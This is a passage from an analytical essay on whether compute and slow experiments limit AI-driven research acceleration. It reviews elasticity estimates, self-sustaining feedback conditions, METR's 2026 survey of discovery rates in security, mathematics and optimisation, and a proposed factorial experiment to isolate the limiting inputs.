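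Davidson also argues that a laboratory with abundant reasoning could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Because he relies on intuition to reject the estimates that imply a low ceiling, this part of his case won't persuade anyone who doesn't share that intuition.

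He says the value of *ρ* within that range makes little difference until reasoning has grown about 100,000-fold. His own formula suggests it matters sooner, since 1,000 times as much reasoning makes progress 10 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if *ρ* is 0.

His best argument is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. AI progress would then increase the supply of both experiments and reasoning, which would raise the limit that experiments place on the pace of research.

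### Experiments at the largest scale

A sceptic can answer that experiments on small models don't always predict what will happen in large ones. On this view, the scarce input is experiments close to the size of a company's largest training run. Suppose such an experiment takes 1% as much compute as that run. The number a company can afford is then

*E* = 100 × (total compute) / (compute of the largest run).

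A company with enough compute for 1,000 training runs the size of its largest will still have enough for only 1,000 if it buys ten times as many chips and also makes its largest run ten times bigger. More efficient algorithms don't increase that number either, as long as the company uses them to make its largest model better instead of training it with less compute.

Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Davidson also argues that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run.

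Growth in research labour over the same decade weakens the second reply. With *ρ* = −0.4, ten times as much reasoning and half as many experiments would still speed up progress by about 46%. Steady progress is therefore compatible with experiments and reasoning being strong complements. A commenter on the forum version of the post also doubted that individual companies run fewer of these experiments than before. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still put half its training compute into 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale.

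Another commenter argued against the original version of the argument, in which compute is the scarce input. The commenter estimated that over 13 years the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold, and research labour 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour should by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would be nearly worthless, but companies keep buying them.

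Davidson found this persuasive but conceded that it works less well against the near-frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less. He guessed that the effective supply of research labour grew only about tenfold in a decade, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With *ρ* = −0.4, a tenfold change would make experiments scarcer without making extra labour useless.

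He also considers that, even with unlimited chips, a laboratory could run only so many experiments one after another. He doubts that this would hold progress below ten times today's pace, because a limit that strict would have made it pointless to expand research in other sciences beyond a certain size, and he knows of no case where that has happened.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines one as a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, achieved within a year on existing hardware. A range this wide is reasonable, since all the arguments so far depend on factory data and intuition.

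### What AI companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* from AI companies' choices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage *w*, the price of compute *r* and the amount of research compute.

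Their method assumes that each company buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute that achieves its research goals. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company should buy more of it per employee, and the size of the response reveals *σ*:

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* · ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *H* is the number of employees. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a *σ* of 0.5 means that compute per employee rises by 41%, while a *σ* of 2 means that it quadruples.

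One version uses compute as the input, and the other uses the number of near-frontier experiments. The estimate of *σ* was 2.58 with compute, which makes reasoning a good substitute for compute, and −0.10 with experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative *σ*, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that extra reasoning achieves nothing without extra experiments.

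The same spending figures can support opposite conclusions. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a company's wages stay constant, the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth of its old level, and the largest training run becomes a hundred times bigger. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much. Over the same period, the company's compute spending rises from $1 to $3 for every $1 of wages.

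In the formula, the ratio of spending on the other input to spending on wages is proportional to (*w*/*p*)^(*σ*−1), where *p* is that input's price. If the input is compute, its price fell tenfold and its share of spending rose, so the company must have been replacing labour with compute. Solving 3 = 10^(*σ*−1) gives a *σ* of about 1.5. If the input is experiments, their price rose tenfold and the company still spent a larger share on them, so it must have found them hard to replace. Solving 3 = 0.1^(*σ*−1) gives a *σ* of about 0.5.

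Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and assumptions.

| Data used | *σ* if the input is compute | *σ* if the input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. With equal weights, it would imply a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace. Its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be 1 or slightly more, which would mean no ceiling.

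The near-zero estimates have a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. The second version also partly explains research compute per employee using training compute, which the assumption makes exactly three times research compute. This leaves little variation for relative prices to explain and pushes the estimate of *σ* towards zero, whatever its true value.

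The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this is their coarsest variable and that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

The first version isn't reliable either. If compute were the right input, including the size of the largest training run shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. Both versions also treat all employees as equally skilled, so they can't show whether smarter or faster researchers would need fewer experiments. The study is most useful for showing that the disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

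### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Fixed compute can hold back AI progress even if there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the return to research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A return of 1 means that doubling all research inputs doubles the efficiency of AI software. If AI systems took over the research, progress would accelerate explosively only if the return were above 1.

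They used annual growth rates in logarithms, where 1.1 means roughly a tripling. OpenAI's compute spending had grown at 1.3, its staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. With about two thirds of the research budget going to compute, the return is

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This counts growth in both inputs. If compute stays fixed and *ρ* is 0, only reasoning's third of the total keeps growing, and the return falls to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, based on counts of published papers, were mostly above 1 before this adjustment and below 1 after it. Davidson also considers *ρ* = 0 but thinks the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion, so agreeing on *ρ* wouldn't settle the question.

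Cunningham and colleagues follow the whole loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, and the condition is that the product of the three exceeds 1:

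(algorithmic gain from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from algorithms) > 1.

They set the first term to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assumed that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

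For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To meet the threshold over the whole period, research would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

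The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the effect, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Research also speeds up by less than the staff's gain, because experiments still need compute. If labour has a weight of one third and *ρ* is 0, a fourfold gain for staff speeds up research by only 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times, or 3% per point.

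But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. If research inputs were growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, it would rise to about 23%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so recent input growth could well be faster than threefold a year. Comparing 15% with 9% therefore gives only weak evidence that AI progress isn't yet sustaining itself.

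Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that past algorithmic progress helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) · *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until *T* also rises. Researchers may have found algorithms that depend on scale only because they expected compute to keep growing, in which case they might find different ones if that growth stopped.

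### Waiting for physical experiments

Some laboratory experiments take a fixed time no matter how much a company spends on chips or anything else. Human cells in culture often take about a day to divide, so following ten divisions takes about ten days. Mice need roughly ten weeks per generation, so a ten-generation breeding experiment takes about two years. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years must follow them for that long.

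Materials scientists face similar waits. Finding out how an alloy deforms over 10,000 hours of heat and load takes nearly 14 months. Engineers can get results sooner by testing the alloy at a higher temperature and extrapolating, but only if they know that it fails in the same way at both temperatures.

Good reasoning can sometimes shorten the wait for results. Suppose a battery test takes 1,000 charging cycles of two hours each, or about 83 days. If a model could predict the outcome from the first 100 cycles, most tests could stop after about 8 days. Researchers would first have to run enough full-length tests to show that the predictions were reliable, and might have to run more for a new battery chemistry.

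Much laboratory work also involves manual tasks. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as writing articles and grant applications, and for one of the five most important. These are rough judgements, and a count of tasks doesn't show how much time each one takes. Some of the other eight, such as planning studies, also require a good deal of reasoning.

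Automated laboratories shorten waits caused by a lack of staff or equipment, because robots can work at night and run many tests at once. They can't make cells divide faster, but running more tests in each round can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses that has an effect, every higher dose also works, and each test takes three weeks. Testing one dose at a time, and halving the remaining range after each result, takes up to ten rounds, or 30 weeks. With 31 evenly spaced doses per round, the search takes two rounds, or six weeks.

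| Doses tested at once | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 weeks |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 3 weeks |

Testing one dose per round halves the range each time, while testing nine at once cuts it to a tenth. Adding robots cannot bring the time below three weeks. Testing doses in parallel also saves less time if each round needs something the previous round produced, such as a new strain of mice.

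Simulation can remove the wait for laboratory results by replacing the test with a computation. If a simulated test takes an hour, ten in a row take ten hours instead of 30 weeks. But errors accumulate when each test depends on the last. If each simulated result has a 10% chance of being misleading, all ten are right only about 35% of the time. Researchers would still need some physical tests along the way, though far fewer. They would also need enough compute to run the simulations, so compute could replace laboratory time as the limit.

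Davidson suggested in the comments on his post that AI systems could learn more from the same experiments because copies can share what they see. If an advance takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might see 10 of them, while the AI system would learn from all 1,000. A commenter pointed out that human colleagues also learn from each other. In this example, sharing results doesn't reduce the number of experiments that have to be run.

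This laboratory work is easy to overlook when an AI system gets the credit for a discovery. If an AI system identifies a new enzyme from findings that a research group spent four years collecting, those four years should count toward the time the discovery took. The AI system may still have saved a lot of time if people would have needed years more to reach the same conclusion from the same findings. But if they would have needed only another three months, it shortened the whole project by about 6%.

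## Which fields have sped up since AI began making discoveries

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR compared three fields where computers can easily check results. They found that reports of software flaws had risen sharply and that mathematics had probably sped up, but that optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient algorithms, showed no clear change. Easy checking is therefore not enough by itself to speed up a field, so slow experiments can't be the only thing holding discovery back.

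METR plotted every public series of discoveries it could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when the effects of AI might have become visible. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI. This avoids arguments about who deserves credit, but a change of slope could have causes other than AI. For example, software companies may have put more people on security in the same months.

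AI agents collected and analysed all the data. METR audited their work but warns that mistakes probably remain. A few errors couldn't produce an eightfold rise, but they could easily hide or create a small one.

### Software flaws

The table shows how many vulnerabilities four software projects or companies disclosed. The yearly pace is the total for 2026 if disclosures continue at the same rate for the rest of the year.

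| Source | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | 2026 reports that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The increase extends beyond these four. By early August, the US National Vulnerability Database had as many entries for 2026 as for all of 2025.

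AI gets credit for most of the extra reports on cURL and OpenSSL, but for only 1.3% of Microsoft's. Microsoft's researchers may use AI without recording it, and the company said in July that customers would see more security updates as AI helped defenders find more issues. The credits are also a rough guide to AI use, since 14 of the 15 on cURL name a finder who works for an AI security company but don't include the method used.

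Many of the new flaws are minor. Across METR's sources, the more severe categories also grew, but more slowly than the rest. For example, cURL disclosed 2 vulnerabilities above the lowest severity rating in 2025 and 14 in the first half of 2026. AI is credited in only 3 of those 14.

The number of software flaws that attackers are known to have used has risen much less than the number discovered. VulnCheck, a company that tracks both, found that newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while all vulnerabilities rose by 45%. The gap may close, because attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw. It may also last if defenders are fixing flaws before attackers can use them, or if the extra flaws are of little use to attackers.

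### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians are writing more papers. The main preprint server received 743 new combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. But many papers contain no important discovery, and AI makes papers easier to write, so METR also looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. These lists are better evidence because nobody could choose the problems after seeing which ones AI can solve.

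Most of the lists are too short to show much. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, has 17 solutions. Of these, 13 date from 2010 or earlier, and AI is credited in none of the 17. Mathematicians solved 13 of Ben Green's 100 open problems between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. After Green revised his list in December 2025, people and AI systems solved two more problems and half of another. At the old rate, the expected number of solutions by mid-August was about 1.2. Even if the half counts as a whole, there was about an 11% chance of three or more solutions at that rate.

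The Erdős collection is much larger, but its dates are unreliable. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited on the collection's website, although Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, warns against using it to measure how quickly people solve problems. By these dates, the number of solutions per year rises in 2024, which METR can't explain, and again in 2026, as AI solutions become more common.

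Some of those problems may already have had solutions. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. But according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, and his site listed the problems as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution.

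METR therefore called the acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. That was reasonable in August, but results since then have made the acceleration much harder to doubt.

### Results since August

In early August, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's solutions to ten problems, each at least ten years old. Quartz (2026) reports that the formal proofs, written in Lean, had no unproved steps.

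In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

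OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts from the same model on 6 October, covering 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 6% of all the problems attempted.

One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of a particular function have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width.

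On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast an algorithm can solve certain problems. It also claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound.

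Less than a month later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end.

### What others have checked

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of Lean, has been checked the most thoroughly. The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and several proof checkers written in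 different programming languages accepted it. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved when Alpöge announced his proof, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The Yang–Mills proof has had a narrower check. OpenAI chose five outside physicists, who confirmed on 10 November that the formal proof addresses the right problem. They published about a million lines of code, but not the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they do "not claim to fully understand". Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open.

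A formal proof can be valid without matching the paper that accompanies it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The October manuscripts are much less certain. About 42% came with formal proofs. By 10 October, someone outside OpenAI had rerun the proof about zeros above 7/8, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most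 of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, is among the unchecked results. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to a late November report on 72news.ru (*FT*, 2026). Researchers can therefore use a result before they understand it, although an undetected error would spread to their own work.

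The acceleration in mathematics would be clear even if most of the October manuscripts turned out to be wrong. Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem between 2000 and 2025. In 2026, a solution to the Riemann hypothesis and a probable solution to Navier–Stokes appeared within eleven weeks of each other. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures in Epoch's benchmark also had solutions.

It's harder to say how large the acceleration is. OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, so their publication date is little evidence of when the model found them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. Solving a problem that nobody had posed before isn't comparable to solving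 one from Green's list.

### The optimisation series

METR's seven optimisation series contain little sign of AI.

| Series | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Regular records since September 2025, after a slow start to that year | Five contributions |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun (training an image classifier) | Latest accepted record cut the time from 2.59 seconds by about 23% | That record |
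| Stockfish (chess program) | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One 0.6% gain in speed |
| MIPLIB (a library of optimisation problems) | Still active, but the largest waves of improved solutions came in late 2019 and early 2020 | None stated |
| Gurobi (software for such problems) | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 | None stated |
| Hutter Prize (text compression) | No record since October 2023 | None |
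| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Fell by 0.0024 in six steps after 2010 | None |

Some of these series couldn't have shown an acceleration. The Gurobi figures stop in 2025, before the change METR was looking for. Records for text compression and the matrix exponent are so rare that several months without one mean very little.

Stockfish is much better evidence. A third party runs 20,000 games with every development version, against the same opponent and on the same machine, so if Stockfish had started improving twice as fast as usual, it would probably have been visible by August. The nanoGPT series is harder to interpret. Progress there has been faster since late 2025, and METR thinks this could be because contestants used AI without saying so.

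### Strong results without faster progress

METR is puzzled that optimisation hasn't sped up, given how cheaply TTT-Discover beat the best human results on several problems. A one-time jump on each problem, as in the apple-picking model, could explain this, but there are also simpler explanations.

The same increase in search can look like a sharp acceleration in security but only a brief one in optimisation, because the two fields count discoveries differently. Every new flaw found in a program adds to the security count, while a new algorithm counts only if it beats the best one so far. Suppose AI raises the number of attempts in each field from 100 a year to 1,000. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the expected yearly count rises from 1 to 10 and stays there until flaws become scarce. In Kortum's model, which treats each attempt as an independent draw, the number of new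 records also jumps, but it soon falls back because the record to beat is higher.

This can't explain everything, because speedrun contestants build on each other's records and their attempts are therefore far from independent. But it does mean METR's three fields are not on a common scale.

AI systems have also set their records on problems that METR doesn't track. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, for example, had no effect on the series for the matrix multiplication exponent. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the method gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792, which is lower than the 1969 method's 2.807 but higher than the 2.371 that mathematicians had already reached by other means. Researchers who want to demonstrate a new system can choose problems that suit it, whereas METR chose series with long histories, where people have already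 tried many ideas.

### Four explanations for the difference

METR suggests that fields may differ in how much people spend on AI, how hard the problems are for language models, how much companies disclose, or how good the data are. It hoped to examine these explanations in a follow-up, but its index of research updates, *Notes*, listed none as of 22 November 2026.

Spending on security has been high. Anthropic announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million in access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and fear of AI-assisted attacks may have increased ordinary security work too. If spending explains why security has sped up more than other fields, the slower fields mainly lack inference compute, and paying for more attempts would speed them up. Reasoning speed would matter less, at least in security, because many copies of a model can search different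 programs at once.

Mathematics fits this explanation less well. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that running the model cost $100 to $1,000 for an average result in the October release. If failed attempts cost about the same, attempting all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, far less than Anthropic's donation. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas Navier–Stokes took a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. Hundreds of problems apparently didn't need that much compute, though some may.

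A lack of spending also doesn't seem to explain why progress on the nanoGPT speedrun hasn't sped up. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek has remarked on how many tokens people had spent on it for little result. But METR has no figures for how much anyone has spent on using AI to improve Stockfish and Gurobi, so their steady pace may only mean that few people have tried.

If the problems themselves are harder for language models in some fields, the obstacle could be exploration, reasoning or experiments. Narrow exploration is less of a problem in security, because a system that always looks for the same few kinds of mistake can still find new flaws by moving to another program. In a long-running contest like Stockfish, most of the familiar ideas have already been used, so a system that proposes only those will rarely set a record.

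OpenAI's proof of one half of the Yang–Mills problem built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme apart from its great complexity, and he believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof needed more reasoning along a known route, which more inference compute can supply. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap, the other half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is far off. That half may depend much more on exploration.

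A shortage of experiments is unlikely to be the obstacle in at least one of the series that show no speedup. A record run on CIFAR-10 takes about two seconds on a single chip, so contestants can run a huge number of tests, even after repeating each one to average out random variation. Faster reasoning wouldn't have changed the mathematical record much, because the model took 88 hours to find its solution to Navier–Stokes, a problem that had been open for nearly 90 years.

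If AI companies keep their advances secret, the public series are poor evidence of what limits AI. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made its models generate tokens over 15% more efficiently, a gain that appears in none of METR's series. Anthropic has also restricted how much Claude Fable 5 will help with developing frontier language models, which may leave speedrun contestants with weaker tools than the company's own staff. This could explain slow public progress in training language models, but it's a poor explanation for slow progress on chess programs or the matrix exponent, where AI companies have much less to gain from hiding an advance.

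In mathematics, AI companies have the opposite incentive. A famous proof is good publicity, so they are more likely to hide their failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model couldn't solve. That list, with the compute used on each problem, would help show whether the model lacked the necessary ideas or just needed more attempts.

Poor data could make fields look more different than they are. If discoveries are hard to track, a real acceleration may not appear in the record. Data problems can also exaggerate a rise. Companies date vulnerabilities by when they disclose them, so a backlog of old reports would look like a burst of new discoveries. But the best-measured series, Stockfish's rating, shows no acceleration, so better data alone probably wouldn't show optimisation speeding up as security has.

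## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

To learn why one field moves faster than another, researchers have to raise one input, hold the others fixed and see whether more discoveries follow. Even a complete record of discoveries wouldn't show the cause. The table lists what each of the five explanations predicts.

| Explanation | Change only this | If the explanation is right | Evidence against it |
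|---|---|---|---|
| Too little exploration | Variety of attempts, with their number fixed | The system solves problems that repeated attempts missed | Varied attempts fail on the same problems |
| Poor choice of tests | Who picks the tests, with the ideas and the number of tests fixed | More discoveries per test | Testing every idea finds nothing good that the system had passed over |
| Too little inference compute | Amount of reasoning, with the tests fixed | More discoveries with each increase | No gain from a hundred times as much reasoning |
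| Slow reasoning | Tokens per second, with total tokens fixed | The same discoveries much sooner | Almost the same finishing time |
| Too few experiments | Test budget, with the reasoning fixed | More discoveries | Extra tests go unused or repeat earlier ones |

If adding more of one input doesn't improve results, that doesn't always rule it out as a limit, because two inputs can limit a system at the same time. Suppose an agent has ten ideas and money for ten tests. Adding either ten more ideas or money for ten more tests wouldn't increase the number of ideas tested, but adding both would double it. Researchers therefore have to vary the inputs together as well as one at a time.

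### Why existing records confuse the explanations

Newer models usually improve in several ways at once. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to isolate one of them, the ability to choose and interpret experiments. It tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks. Each model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had up to 40 hours of experiments on one chip.

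Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but when Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its results were statistically indistinguishable from the newer model's. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether a company had built a model with better judgement or let the old one think longer.

Successful searches also tend to get more compute. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared runs by the same agent and model, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the share of its computing budget a run used and its score. Using more compute may improve results, or an agent may continue when its search is going well. Companies probably do the same when they decide which problems get a large swarm of agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which people attribute a difference in output to talent when two equally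 able researchers have different computing budgets.

Unreported failures make this worse. If two laboratories each solve 5% of the problems they attempt, but one attempts 100 and the other 1,000, they will announce 5 and 50 discoveries. If neither reports its failures, the second laboratory's system will look ten times better.

Reasoning speed is hard to separate from total compute. A chip that generates tokens twice as fast also produces twice as many in a day, unless someone stops it at the old total. If discoveries per day then double, the cause could be faster reasoning or more reasoning.

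### An experiment that varies each input

A test could use 100 open problems, such as finding faster algorithms, where a program can reliably score any solution and trial runs help the agent find one. METR gives criteria for choosing such problems. Progress should be fairly regular and take few resources to verify, the agent shouldn't know of later solutions, and earlier agents shouldn't already have made the easy improvements. The last two criteria conflict when researchers choose a starting solution, because the model may have seen improvements on an old one, while a recent one may already include other agents' work. AI companies also rarely disclose whether they have trained a model on a particular problem.

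The experiment gives each of four inputs a low and a high setting.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | 10 | 100 |
| Variety | The same instructions every time | A different approach each time, proposed by the model |
| Reasoning speed | 100 tokens per second | 1,000 tokens per second, with the same total tokens |
| Test budget per problem | 10 chip-hours | 100 chip-hours |

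The agent tries every problem under all 16 combinations of settings, starting each time with no memory of its other attempts. This factorial design is efficient because each comparison uses all 1,600 runs, 800 at the low setting and 800 at the high one. Using the same problems throughout also matters because the choice of problems can affect the results. In *TasteVal*, task selection was the main source of uncertainty because models' results relative to the experts often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks.

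*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out rules for a valid study of this kind. Researchers should fix the budgets, stopping conditions and permitted retries in advance, and keep the model family, tools and data the same. Any human judges shouldn't know which budget produced the results.

Unlike the other inputs, reasoning speed should be judged by how soon the agent solves problems. The agent should solve about as many at either speed, because total tokens and tests stay the same. By Amdahl's law, the time saved depends on the share of each run spent generating tokens. If the agent would make the same decisions at either speed, researchers could calculate the time saved from records of ordinary runs, without faster chips. They would then have 8 combinations left to run.

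At $5 per attempt and $2.50 per chip-hour, the full experiment would cost about $660,000, or $330,000 without the separate speed runs. Harder problems would cost far more. GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts at Erdős conjectures cost around $550 each, and at that price the attempts alone would cost about $24 million without the speed runs.

### How to read the results

The next table shows invented results for three possible outcomes. Each number is how many of the 100 problems the agent solves. Inputs not listed in a row stay at their low settings.

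| Setting | Plateau that variety lifts | Steady gains with spending | Gains only from more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs low | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 attempts | 11 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 varied attempts | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 varied attempts | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 chip-hours of tests | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If more variety lifts a plateau, the cause is too little exploration, because the agent could have found more solutions but kept looking in the same places. JafariRaviz and colleagues saw something similar when splitting a fixed number of queries among separate runs improved the results. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that gains on more realistic tasks usually levelled off after about nine hours. After that, agents used much of their compute on retries, debugging and experiments like the ones they had already run. Researchers could test whether exploration was the problem by restarting those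 agents with different approaches and the same remaining budget.

The system being tested has to come up with the hundred approaches itself, because if a mathematician wrote them, the gain might come from her knowledge of the field. If variety doesn't help, the remaining problems may be too hard for the model, or the approaches may have differed only superficially.

Classifying what the agents tried would help. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the final solutions that AI systems submitted, and it found no solution, from either the AI systems or the human experts, with a component that was missing from the existing literature. On tasks that last 40 chip-hours, a lack of invention therefore doesn't distinguish AI systems from people.

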